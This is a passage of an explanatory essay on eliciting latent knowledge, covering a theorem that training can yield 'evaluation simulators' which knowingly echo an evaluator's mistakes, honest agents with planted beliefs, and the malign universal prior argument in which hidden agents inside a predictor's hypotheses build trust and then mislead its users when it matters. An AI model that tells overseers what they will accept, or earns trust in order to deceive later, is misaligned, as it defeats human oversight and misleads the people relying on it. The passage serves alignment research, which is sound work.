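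2. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the two goals reward the same answers there. They are ambiguous.
3. Imagine an agent with a correct model of the world that pursues agreement with the evaluator under every distribution. By step 2, it is also optimal for the truth-rewarding goal on every training distribution, so an indifferent strategy may output it.
4. Move to a distribution where the evaluator makes a mistake. The agent knows the right answer and gives the evaluator's wrong one.

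Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that judges whether code is correct. To see how the proof works with invented numbers, suppose there are three kinds of code and the evaluator can't spot subtle bugs.

| Code | Evaluator's best guess | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
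| Subtle bug | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

If half the training examples have no bug and half have an obvious one, both agents score 100%. Suppose that after training, 50% of the code has no bug, 10% has an obvious bug and 40% has a subtle one. The honest agent is right every time, and the simulator is right 60% of the time. An evaluator who was still grading would agree with the simulator every time and with the honest agent only 60% of the time.

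Adding code with subtle bugs to the training data doesn't fix this if the evaluator misses the bugs. Suppose such code makes up 5% of the data and the evaluator labels all of it as correct. The honest agent then scores 95% and the simulator 100%, so training actively selects against honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case: if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. This theorem needs no premise about indifference, and it is more worrying in practice because real evaluators do make predictable mistakes.

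### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends mostly on the indifference premise, that a strategy might output any agent that is optimal in training. If some simulator is optimal in training, the strategy might therefore output a simulator. The proof shows that simulators can be optimal in training even with perfect feedback.

Summaries can also easily omit the premise of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues state in their conclusion but not in their abstract. A strategy can rely entirely on feedback about behaviour without being indifferent, because the algorithm may favour some solutions over others that score equally well, a preference called inductive bias. In the code example, the simulator must know which bugs are real and also which ones the evaluator would miss, so an algorithm that favours simple solutions might well settle on the honest agent. ARC tried to create such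 a preference by penalising the reporter, but its counterexamples showed that simplicity can favour the simulator when the predictor is large. The theorem doesn't establish whether inductive bias favours the honest agent or the simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method that depends on inductive bias in this way. Developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is. Users then ask the model to behave as though the evaluator were ideal. A model that simulated an ideal evaluator would give true answers, but no training example comes from one, so the developers have to hope that the model extrapolates correctly from imperfect evaluators.

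The conclusion is also only that the strategy "may" produce a simulator, which could mean in one training run in a billion or in all of them. A result that some strategy produces an honest agent with 99.9% probability wouldn't contradict the theorem, though someone would need to justify the probability.

Another way around the theorem is to look inside the model. If developers could read the agent's beliefs about Y from its internal state, they could tell the honest agent from the simulator even where their answers agree, and reward answers that match the beliefs. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on this, but their theorem gives no evidence about whether it would work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that honesty has no operational definition without insight into what a model takes to be true.

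### An honest agent with a planted belief

Suppose something has tampered with the code-checking agent's beliefs so that it trusts any code that uses a certain library. It sees a buggy program that uses the library, along with enough evidence to reveal the bug. Its model still gives "correct" a probability of 97%, and it answers "correct".

This answer is the agent's best guess, so it is honest by the definition in the theorem, however the agent came by its model.

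Other definitions also don't treat sincere false statements as dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus* classes a false statement that the system believes as incompetence, not dishonesty. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) counts a speaker as deceiving someone only if the speaker doesn't believe the claim. By that definition, whoever planted the belief may have deceived the agent, but the agent hasn't deceived its users. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a predictor can be honest even if a bad prior makes its target probabilities wrong. Evans and colleagues anticipated this problem and concluded that enforcing honesty alone would not be enough, which is part of why they argue for standards of truthfulness.

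The definition of goal misgeneralisation is looser, since it refers only to the agent's behaviour. If someone planted the belief so that bad code would pass whenever they wanted, the agent's answers are optimal for the goal of passing that code. The agent could then meet the definition while being perfectly honest.

The bad agent in the impossibility theorem's proof has a correct model of the world but misreports it. This is a failure of the reporter, so the theorem does not apply to planted beliefs.

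To prove the theorem about predictable mistakes, Friedl and colleagues have to show that the agent doesn't believe the evaluator's wrong answer. They rely on the result that very capable agents have accurate beliefs. That result requires low regret under every local shift, whereas the theorem as stated only requires optimal behaviour in training. An agent that is optimal in training might share the evaluator's mistaken belief that code with subtle bugs is correct, and it would then get full marks for an honest answer. The claim that every such agent is dishonest therefore seems to need the stronger assumption about capability.

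With that stronger assumption, the positive result does apply to some corrupted beliefs, because a false belief about something the agent could have worked out must cause regret under some shift. But developers can only test the shifts they can produce, and someone who wanted a planted belief to survive would choose one that causes no regret under those shifts.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how little behaviour in one environment can reveal about beliefs. They describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, and construct two models of the patients that fit all the training data equally well. They then ask what happens if patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Their equations give the following chances of a good outcome:

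| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI system with either model would choose treatment 1 in training. With the second drug, a system with one model would keep choosing treatment 1 and a system with the other would switch, and nobody could have predicted from the training data which a given system would do. Bellot and colleagues also derive a test for when behaviour in training rules out a choice under a known change. If the nature of the change is unknown, they prove that behaviour in training never rules out any choice.

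The same reasoning can extend the argument of Friedl and colleagues to the second failure, although they don't make this step. An agent's model could agree with the true one on every training distribution and be wrong on some other. If the agent always reports its best guess, it is optimal in training, so an indifferent strategy may output it. On the other distribution it will be honest but wrong. Reading an agent's beliefs directly would expose a simulator, but here it would only confirm that the agent reports what it believes.

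## The universal prior: a predictor shaped by hypotheses that manipulate it

The honest but mistaken agent in that last argument has a bad model by accident, because nothing in training ruled the model out. Theorists have also described an idealised predictor whose errors would be caused deliberately, by agents inside its hypotheses. Even if a reporter translated all the predictor's beliefs perfectly, the vault's owner could still hear that a stolen diamond was safe, because those agents had arranged for the predictor to expect that.

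The predictor is Solomonoff induction, a method for forecasting any sequence of data, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Paul Christiano described how hypotheses could manipulate it in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) added examples, rough numbers and replies to objections. Christiano and Xu later wrote ARC's ELK report with Ajeya Cotra.

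### Solomonoff induction

The hypotheses are computer programs. Each one runs without input and prints a string of 0s and 1s, and it fits the data so far if its output begins with that data. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. No program on the list may be the opening part of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The term 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of writing p by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the prior this way, from the probability of sampling a hypothesis. Other accounts start from the length of a hypothesis's shortest encoding, its Kolmogorov complexity.

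To predict the next bit, the recipe compares the two ways the string could continue:

P(next bit is 1, given x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose the data is 0101 and only two programs fit. One repeats "01" forever and takes 20 bits to write. The other prints 0101 followed by endless 1s and takes 25 bits. The first is 5 bits shorter, so it has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second, and the chance that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%.

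Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because no algorithm can determine in general what every program will eventually print. People study it as an ideal predictor because its errors are bounded. Programs that share a core and differ in their remaining bits can act together as one probabilistic hypothesis. If such a hypothesis has weight w, the universal prior gives any data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Schmidhuber (2002) states the general property that, up to a constant factor, the universal prior exceeds every computable distribution.

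A forecast that gave probability q to what happened loses −log₂ q bits, so a 50% forecast loses one bit and a 25% forecast loses two. Over all time, the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a hypothesis with prior weight w. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture loses at most about 10 bits more than it does, however long the data runs. This bound limits the total extra loss but doesn't determine when it occurs.

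A program's running time does not affect its weight in the prior, so a very short program may perform an enormous amount of computation. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A translator program of fixed size can convert one language into another, so the priors based on any two languages differ by at most a constant factor, but Xu points out that this factor can be large.

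### How a short program could come to contain a manipulator

Xu describes four kinds of program that could predict what a person will type next under the universal prior. The first simulates the person and the room. The second simulates the whole Earth. The third simulates the universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. It may well be shorter than the first two, since the starting conditions of the universe are probably simpler than those of a planet or a room. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and reads the typing from their simulation. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, the fourth program could be the shortest.

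Xu compares this with an awkward version of Python in which programmers must type every character of a command ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and the language has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to type each letter of exec ten times and put the normal program in quotation marks. If the awkward language had a safety feature that Python lacked, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

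The argument then goes as follows:

1. A few simple rules can produce a rich world. The Game of Life is one example, and some very short programs simulate worlds of this kind.
2. Given enough space and time, evolution produces agents with preferences in some of these worlds, and the agents spread until they control much of what is there.
3. They discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that a program simulating their world carries a lot of weight in the universal prior, so their behaviour affects the forecasts of anyone elsewhere who uses that prior.
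4. They look for places in other universes where people base important decisions on the prior, and work out what data those people have seen. They also work out which parts of their own world a short program would be likely to read its output from, such as one particular cell sampled at regular intervals.
5. They write the matching data there. Their program goes on predicting correctly and keeps its weight, while programs that predict badly lose theirs.
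6. When a decision comes up that they care about, they write whatever will push it their way.

People could in principle do the same. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control that program's output by moving iron. The program has very little weight because it is long, so agents who wanted influence would look for shorter ones.

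Xu estimates that specifying such a world takes 16 bytes: 6 for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output. He widens this to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By contrast, he guesses that any successful program must contain at least a million bytes of information to have arrived at one important decision by one user of the prior, though he admits that this estimate is somewhat circular.

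The contrast matters less than it seems to, because a program's weight depends on how many bits longer it is than its rivals, not on the ratio of their lengths. A program 100 bytes longer than a rival has 2⁸⁰⁰ times less weight, even if both are about a megabyte long. The comparison therefore depends on whether the alien universe and its read-out take fewer bits to specify than our own physics plus the directions for finding one camera in it.

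The agents don't need to predict well everywhere, which Christiano and Xu consider a very powerful advantage. They care only about worlds that use a version of the prior in which their own universe is short to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds do. If only one decision in a thousand matters, the agents can ignore the rest too. By concentrating on the cases they care about, they can bet between a billion and a trillion times as heavily on each one, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

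### Two hypotheses and one vault

Suppose the vault's predictor works this way and only two hypotheses remain after all the footage so far. The true one describes our physics, the vault and the camera. The manipulative one describes another universe whose inhabitants output the footage. Both have given the same probability to every frame, but the manipulative program is 3 bits shorter, so it has 8 times the weight, 89% against 11%.

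A thief has taken the diamond and left the camera showing an undisturbed room. The owner wants to know whether someone who opened the vault would find the diamond there. The true hypothesis gives this a probability of 1%, and the manipulative one gives it 99%. The mixture gives

(8/9 × 0.99) + (1/9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.88.

A direct translator reports that the diamond is very probably safe. The report is faithful, since 88% is what the predictor believes.

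Watching the camera for longer leaves the manipulative hypothesis favored 8 to 1 over the true one, because both predict the same footage. But the manipulative hypothesis gives only a 1% chance that the vault is empty, while the true hypothesis gives 99%. If someone opens the vault and finds it empty, their weights become proportional to 8/9 × 0.01 and 1/9 × 0.99, so the weight of the manipulative hypothesis falls from 89% to about 7%.

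The error guarantee holds throughout. When the vault turns out to be empty, the mixture loses about 3.07 bits, against 0.01 for the true hypothesis. The guarantee limits the mixture's excess loss to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, over all time. The manipulators have used almost all of that allowance on the question the owner needed answered.

The result depends heavily on the difference in program length:

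| Manipulative program compared with the true one | Its weight while people watch only the camera | Predicted chance that the diamond is there | Its weight once someone finds the vault empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits longer | 11% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Equal length | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% | 88% | 7% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

In the last row, one discovery is not enough to discredit the manipulators, but a second of the same kind would bring them below 10%.

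Here the owner could look before acting, unlike in the cases ELK is meant for. Surprise inspections would help only if the manipulators couldn't foresee them, and agents who can model the owner well enough to predict his footage may also be able to predict when he will check. But the two hypotheses disagree sharply about the diamond, and some proposed algorithms would treat that as a reason to stop and defer to people.

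### What the translator would be translating

Solomonoff induction predicts only observations, so the 88% is a forecast of an observation, but the owner asked about a diamond. Under the true hypothesis, a direct translator can search the program's variables for the diamond and report where it is. The manipulative program has variables for an alien universe, its inhabitants and the place where they write their output. Whether the program also contains a diamond depends on how the inhabitants produce the footage.

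The simulators might model the vault in detail, down to the carbon atoms on the pedestal. In a version of the argument by Wei Dai, which Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, they go further and build full-scale physical copies of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. Such a copy has an ordinary vault with an ordinary diamond, and the translator can find the diamond as easily as in the true hypothesis. Or the simulators might calculate only the pixels, in which case their world would contain pictures of a diamond but no diamond.

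So somebody has to decide what counts as a faithful answer. If a simulated diamond counts as the diamond, the owner hears 88%. If only a diamond outside any simulation counts, the manipulative hypothesis contributes nothing and the owner hears about 0.1%, which is 1% of the true hypothesis's one-ninth share. If the translator leaves out every hypothesis in which the question has no answer, the owner hears 1%.

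The last convention gives the right figure, but manipulators who simulated the whole vault would get around it. ARC's description of the direct translator doesn't specify which convention to use, and the footage isn't enough to decide.

A translator could also warn the owner that the predictor assigns 89% probability to agents in another universe producing the data. This warning would be both faithful and useful, but to give it, the translator would have to recognise agents and an output channel among the variables of a world that people have never seen. ARC's ontology identification problem is already hard when the AI system's variables and the human ones describe the same room.

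### Truth that is hidden and truth that is absent

To mislead the owner at the right moment, the manipulators may have to track real events closely, including the theft of the diamond. If so, a computer or a mind somewhere in their simulated world represents the diamond as stolen, and the agents leave this out of what they output. By ARC's informal criterion, the predictor then knows about the theft. An elicitation method would have to find this knowledge in the records of a civilisation that has a motive to conceal it.

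The true hypothesis, which has 11% of the weight, also contains the fact, and nobody is hiding it there. A reporter that listed the leading hypotheses separately, instead of averaging them, would reveal the disagreement if it could translate both.

In the other version, the predictor discards the true hypothesis because it can't keep them all in practice. Suppose it discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below 20%, and the true one does. If the remaining program contains agents who calculate only pixels, and who output an image of an untouched diamond because that suits them, nothing in the predictor represents the theft, so a better reporter can't help. The owner would need new evidence, or a predictor with a different prior or a lower threshold for discarding hypotheses.

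The owner hears much the same reassurance in either case. The predictor's overall belief also shows no sign of manipulation from the inside. One participant in the discussion under Wyeth's post wrote of malign hypotheses: "They're just beliefs about the way the world is." Another had suggested that an agent could protect itself by resolving never to do what simulators want, which would remove their reason to manipulate it. The reply was that an agent chooses its actions using its beliefs, so it can't decide to ignore them as malign without some further belief that they are.

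### Motive and precision

Critics have doubted almost every step of this argument since it appeared, mostly in blog posts and their comment threads. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page last edited in February 2026, lists ten of the posts, dated from 2018 to 2025.

The agents might lack a motive to manipulate the prior, since simulating other universes would take a vast amount of computing power that they could use for things they value in their own universe. Different civilisations would also push in different directions, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that studying other universes takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, and the agents can spread this over many targets. A hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may dominate any one decision. And if a hundred equally influential civilisations competed over a decision,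 each could intervene with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains.

Xu also considers whether distrust of the prior would remove the reason to manipulate it, since manipulation achieves nothing if nobody uses the prior for decisions. That works only if every civilisation sees the danger, and one with enormous computing power might start basing decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thought of it. Wyeth doubts the motive for a different reason. The agents have to care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake.

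In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) objects that the agents could not do the research the story requires. They could influence the universal prior, but they can't simulate anyone who uses it, because it is uncomputable and they live inside a computable program. They could only simulate people who use a computable substitute. People choose substitutes that work in practice, and those would favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe of irrelevant galaxies is very slow, so the agents couldn't influence these practical predictors.

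Timing is a further problem. A predictor that gave the agents weight would have to run their program, among others. To see what the predictor did with their output, the agents would have to simulate a world that contains a simulation of themselves, and each layer runs more slowly than the one around it. By the time the inner copy reached the moment when the predictor reads their output, the agents themselves would be long past that moment.

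A commenter replied that an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals the government will trust and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the agents need only understand the predictor well enough to exploit it.

The same commenter granted that a predictor making the best possible use of its computation would not have this problem, since no agent inside it could predict better than the rest, but actual algorithms leave room for improvement. This seems a fair answer, but it means the danger depends on how much better an inner agent could predict than the algorithm that runs it, and no longer follows from the formula for the universal prior. Nobody in the exchange estimated that difference.

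Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, to which Christiano replied at length, questions how precise the agents can be. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. If the agents live on a machine's working tapes, they can learn the rules of their own world, but the rules for what the machine writes on its separate output tape don't affect anything they can observe.

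In Cohen's example, the machine reads three tapes, each showing one of two symbols, and has ten internal states, which makes 80 situations. In each one it might write 0, write 1 or write nothing, so there are 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, more than 10³⁸. The agents have no evidence to favour any of them, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a value that is independent of everything they know. Cohen adds that sensible agents don't stake resources on a guess they expect to be wrong.

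Christiano answers with a story told from the agents' point of view. A civilisation that has lasted for an immense time finds that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. It has simulated huge numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. It decides, with a probability of only 1%, to try to influence those civilisations, which lowers its weight by about 7 bits. It then writes its chosen data in the highest-energy events in its universe, in patterns of star-sized clumps of matter, in the output of vast numbers of cameras, and wherever else a short rule might read it, but it never learns whether any of this works.

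Christiano replies that the true hypothesis faces the same precision problem, since none of Cohen's 3⁸⁰ simple rules would read off the data from a camera on Earth either. A program that did so would need many extra states to find the camera, and he thinks many more rules of that length would read something a determined civilisation could control than would read the camera. The agents can ignore the rules they can't influence and cover many of the others at once. He concedes that a camera on the early Earth is easier to pick out because it sits earlier in history, in a world with fewer competing structures, but he considers this a small effect. Cohen's impossibility result is sound for a single guess about a fixed set of rules, but it doesn't establish which of the two kinds of longer rule is more common. Neither side has calculated that.

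### Whether the manipulative program is really shorter

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for a million bits and then switch to lying without containing an instruction to switch. The program specifies only a world, a starting state and a place to read from. The world's inhabitants devise the plan to predict well first and mislead later, so the switch adds nothing to the program's length.

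Specifying when to start reading also takes bits, and the agents appear only late in their universe's history. But a late start may not take many more bits to specify than an early one, because some enormous numbers can be written in very few bits. The program that finds our camera must specify a starting time as well.

Wei Dai's version, as Wyeth quotes it, compares the two lengths directly. Call the real planet's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria, and suppose they share the same laws of physics. Writing K for the length of the shortest description, the two programs have these lengths:

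- Real planet: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the planet)
- Simulated planet: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the simulation)

The simulation technology doesn't need a separate description, because it arises as Adversaria's history unfolds. The total description lengths for the real planet and a simulated one could therefore be nearly equal. Adversaria could run a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real planet, and together they would far outweigh it.

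The simulators can also stop a simulation once they have intervened in it and start another from an untouched copy. This makes the two-hypothesis example less reassuring. Opening the vault lowers the weight on simulators who lied about this diamond, but not on those who haven't intervened yet.

Wyeth long thought the argument mistaken. He supposed that if the universal prior is a sound way to reason and gives weight to being in a simulation, people should too. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that a computer is running it. From its starting point, the data could just as well come from inside a star or from a random cloud of dust. The program for the real planet must therefore use bits to specify that the data comes from a sensor attached to a reasoning machine.

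Adversaria gets most of that automatically, because its inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers, so they simulate planets with life and ignore dust clouds. A human reasoner would not be surprised to be a thinking thing on an inhabited planet, and a predictor that took the same fact for granted would give Adversaria a much smaller advantage.

He still doubts that the argument works. Adversaria has to be simple and produce intelligent life early enough that specifying the right moment takes few bits. Its inhabitants also need a lot of spare computation, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. These requirements reduce its prior advantage, which isn't large.

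The shrinking follows from a counting argument. If the simulators intervene at pivotal moments that are short to describe, there can't be many such moments, since fewer than 1,024 things have a description under 10 bits. These moments become rarer over time, and each one that passes without an intervention is evidence against the simulators. But the effect is slow, so the predictor might remain under some suspicion of interference for many years, including when it makes its most important decisions. Wyeth ends by guessing that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

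The estimates of length on both sides are guesses, and a small change in them can reverse the outcome. In the table above, a change of six bits, from 3 longer to 3 shorter, moves the owner's answer from 12% to 88%. Christiano and Xu's argument gives good reason to think that manipulative hypotheses have some weight, but much weaker support for the claim that they have most of it.

### From an uncomputable ideal to a trained network

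Several critics dismiss the argument because no one will ever run the vault on Solomonoff induction. Three lines of reply try to extend the argument to predictors that someone could build.

The malign-prior argument does not depend on the universal prior. In Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. The oracle always tries to make its best prediction, and ordinary calculation favours war. But the oracle also considers whether it is more likely to be in a simulation than in the real crisis. If it concludes that it is, the simulators' preferences influence its honest forecast.

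Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, similarly thinks that any sufficiently powerful AI system is exposed to this manipulation if it favours simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as accounts of its own observations and can reason well about what other universes contain. A commenter replied that people don't behave like this. He said no cosmological argument would persuade him to stab a relative, because concrete attachments outweigh abstract reasoning. Kosoy answered that people do hurt others to help them when they are sure enough, as surgeons do. The exchange doesn't settle whether a system trained on human-like data would ever become that sure.

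The obvious repair is to penalise slow programs, since the manipulators need a program that runs for a very long time. Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" in 2002, but his reason was that the universal prior gives high probability to data that would be extremely hard to compute. Xu thinks a speed prior might reduce the weight of simulated civilisations. He also reports a counterargument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that a fast program can include slower parts. For example, the quickest way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a neural network and then use it, and the search may not have time to make the network as fast as possible. The network could then use the extra time for something other than prediction.

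Another repair Xu discusses is randomising the prior. If the programming language that defines program length depended on precise details of history, manipulators would have to simulate those details exactly to know which prior they were trying to influence. This would remove most of the 30 to 40 bits they gain by concentrating on favourable cases, unless accurate simulation is easy for some of them or they can coordinate.

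A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed making the recipe computable by considering only programs up to some fixed length and running time. The guarantee on errors still holds, in that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program within those limits by at most the number of bits needed to specify that program.

The reply was that our universe takes far too long to simulate, so the time limit excludes the true hypothesis. The best surviving program may then be a more efficient predictor with its own prior and possibly its own goals. Such a program could predict well for as long as necessary, then make a false prediction when it mattered. The error guarantee doesn't prevent this because, as the vault example showed, 3 bits of loss can be enough. The sceptical commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the guarantee would rule such programs out.

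A network that learns to forecast footage also has an implicit prior, its inductive bias. Xu notes that Christiano applied roughly the same reasoning to that prior and concluded that it was likely to generalise catastrophically.

But some of the details that give the original argument its force don't transfer to trained networks. A network has limited computation, so it can't contain a civilisation that evolves over billions of years. Training also doesn't keep a list of every hypothesis with a weight for each. The structure of the two-hypothesis example does carry over, because a component can still gain influence by predicting well and later depart from the truth where nobody checks. That component would more plausibly be a learned optimiser than a society in another universe.

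## What the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report covers and what it sets aside

Christiano and Xu had both written about hypotheses that manipulate a predictor before they worked on ELK, but their ELK report doesn't discuss the subject. The terms "universal prior" and "Solomonoff" don't appear in its text or footnotes, and none of its scenarios has agents inside the predictor's hypotheses who mislead the predictor's users.

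Two passages come close to discussing malign predictors. Christiano and colleagues mention that a predictor might involve "internal competition and selection", but they don't develop the idea. In a footnote on how much information a predictor must contain, they add that it might describe very simple initial conditions from which people later evolve. Xu's manipulative program also begins with a simple universe that eventually produces intelligent life. In the footnote, Christiano and colleagues group such predictors with others that contain their own optimizers, but they don't consider whether the evolved minds might want to distort the forecasts.

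The omission follows from how they defined success and from the order in which they chose to work.

### The definition of success

An ELK problem starts from an ordinary trained model, which Christiano and colleagues call the "unaligned benchmark". It consists of an architecture, a loss function that measures the model's errors, and a procedure that adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. For the vault, the benchmark is the predictor before anyone has added a reporter. A solution supplies a modified model that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The result has to meet three conditions:

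1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
3. When someone does ask, it doesn't give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer.

None of these conditions requires the model's beliefs to be true. If the benchmark forecasts footage well by relying on a manipulative hypothesis, a model that relies on the same hypothesis meets the second condition. A reporter that faithfully states the model's false belief meets the third.

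The breaker must in turn show that the model knows its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues think this is easiest when the model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while claiming that the event didn't happen. A manipulated predictor need not contradict itself this way. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, it gave an 88% chance that someone who opened the vault would find the diamond, and a faithful reporter gave the same figure.

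The definition allows a builder to change the predictor as well as the reporter. In the discussion under the report's announcement, ARC said it was open to training the predictor differently to make it more interpretable. But it was wary of changing the predictor's loss function, because the builder would then have to argue that the forecasts wouldn't get worse. Anyone who wanted to remove manipulative hypotheses would have to make the same argument, which could be hard because those hypotheses gain weight by forecasting well.

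### Whether the predictor knows

Whether a malign predictor can violate the third condition depends on what it means for a model to know something. Christiano and colleagues list several signs of knowledge besides a feature of the computation that tracks the fact and improves the forecasts. The question should be about something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. The competing answers should be very different, and the model should be able to predict how people use the relevant words. On the input in question, the model should also forecast better than it would have if its answer had been right.

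That last sign is hard to apply to a perfect replica, since the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is real. But Christiano and colleagues don't say any of these signs is necessary. They offer them as strong evidence when they occur together, and leave the final decision to human judgment.

The table applies these tests to four systems that all answer "safe" after a thief has taken the diamond.

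| Predictor | Reporter | Does part of the computation track the diamond? | Is this a counterexample by ARC's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Human simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Merely mistaken | Direct translator | No | No |
| Manipulated, with a record of the theft somewhere inside it | Direct translator | Yes | Arguably |
| Manipulated, with nothing inside it but pictures of a diamond | Direct translator | No | No |

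In the third row, the manipulators' own record meets ARC's informal criterion, so a breaker could argue that the model knew about the theft. But the wrong answer came from the direct translator, the reporter the builder was trying to produce. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that after solving the clear cases they could look for others "where it wasn't even clear what the reporter should do", and this would be one of them.

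In the last row, the computation tracks only the image of a diamond. ARC argues that a correct forecast of tampered footage must account for the tampering, but this argument is weaker here because a predictor can forecast an unchanging picture without modeling why it doesn't change.

Christiano and colleagues expected the field to have made a lot of progress by the time people were arguing about whether a model "really" knew something. That was a sensible reason to postpone the third row, since every method they had considered failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. The same reason doesn't apply to the last row, where the model plainly doesn't know about the theft. This case would remain outside the definition however much progress researchers made on ELK.

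### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues also limited the questions a reporter has to answer. In what they call narrow elicitation, people ask only about things they already understand, in situations where the answer would be clear to someone who knew all the facts. Ajeya Cotra explained in a comment under ARC's announcement that a thief could use technology no person could follow, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

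The aim is to find out whether things look normal for the normal reason. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". Alice assumes that he learned this and is now recalling it. If a tiny machine has replaced that part of his brain and is making him say the word, it would be clearly wrong to tell her that he learned it in school. But if she asks for a random number and he says "7" after the machine has nudged one of his neurons, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an answer, because Alice had no explanation in mind that the machine could make false.

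The report also discusses people who have a false theory. Some people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the system should tell them that miasma was present, because something real is causing the pattern they call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should not. The AI system has the better theory in this example, and the report gives no borderline example in which the people do.

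The narrow standard might still help with a manipulated predictor. The first abnormal explanation on the report's list is that the data may not be coming from the camera. A predictor that gives 89% of its weight to a hypothesis in which agents elsewhere compute the pixels also gives 89% to this explanation. The reporter wouldn't have to describe the agents, because ARC would accept an answer as vague as "it happened by chance" as long as it ruled out the normal explanation.

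The warning would be the same every day, though, so it wouldn't tell the owner when the theft occurred. And if the manipulators had built a full copy of the vault, a camera in that copy really would be filming a diamond, and the reporter could truthfully describe the situation as normal.

Some early readers thought that narrow questions relied too much on human judgment. Charlie Steiner worried about assuming that people are competent to judge everything of interest until something goes wrong, particularly when an AI system's search for good-looking plans might push towards the limits of their judgment. ARC replied that it asks a system only to avoid unambiguously bad answers. An answer probably isn't unambiguously bad if some way of presenting the facts would lead a person to defensibly agree with it.

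Christiano and colleagues thought narrow answers might be enough because people could use them to stay safe and leave the harder questions to their future selves. In a rough version of the plan, a person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks the one whose judgment they would most trust, perhaps preferring one who has eaten to one who missed a meal. That version picks a successor, and so on through a long chain, and the AI system takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like.

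Only the first person in the chain exists yet, so the AI system has to predict what the others would say. Christiano and colleagues expect this to go well if the system is as capable as its unaligned rivals, reasons competently about people, and honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts. A predictor with malign beliefs could be very capable, entirely honest, and competent at reasoning about people wherever anyone had tested it, yet still be wrong about what the last person in the chain would want.

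### Ontology identification first

Christiano and colleagues tentatively divide ELK into two main difficulties, ontology identification and learned optimization. Apart from one appendix, the rest of the report is about ontology identification, the case where the predictor simply does inference.

In the report, "learned optimization" means optimization inside the predictor that creates an ELK problem of its own. The definition is this narrow because any predictor that does inference is optimizing in a sense. For example, a predictor might work out what objects are in a room and then train a small model to simulate how they interact. The small model could contain knowledge that a reporter built for the main model couldn't read.

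The Alignment Research Center calls ontology identification the "base case". Dealing with a model inside the predictor would require the inner training process to produce an honest reporter too, and nobody can say how to encourage that without knowing how to produce one for a simple predictor. The center started with the simple predictor because it can be studied without the inner model.

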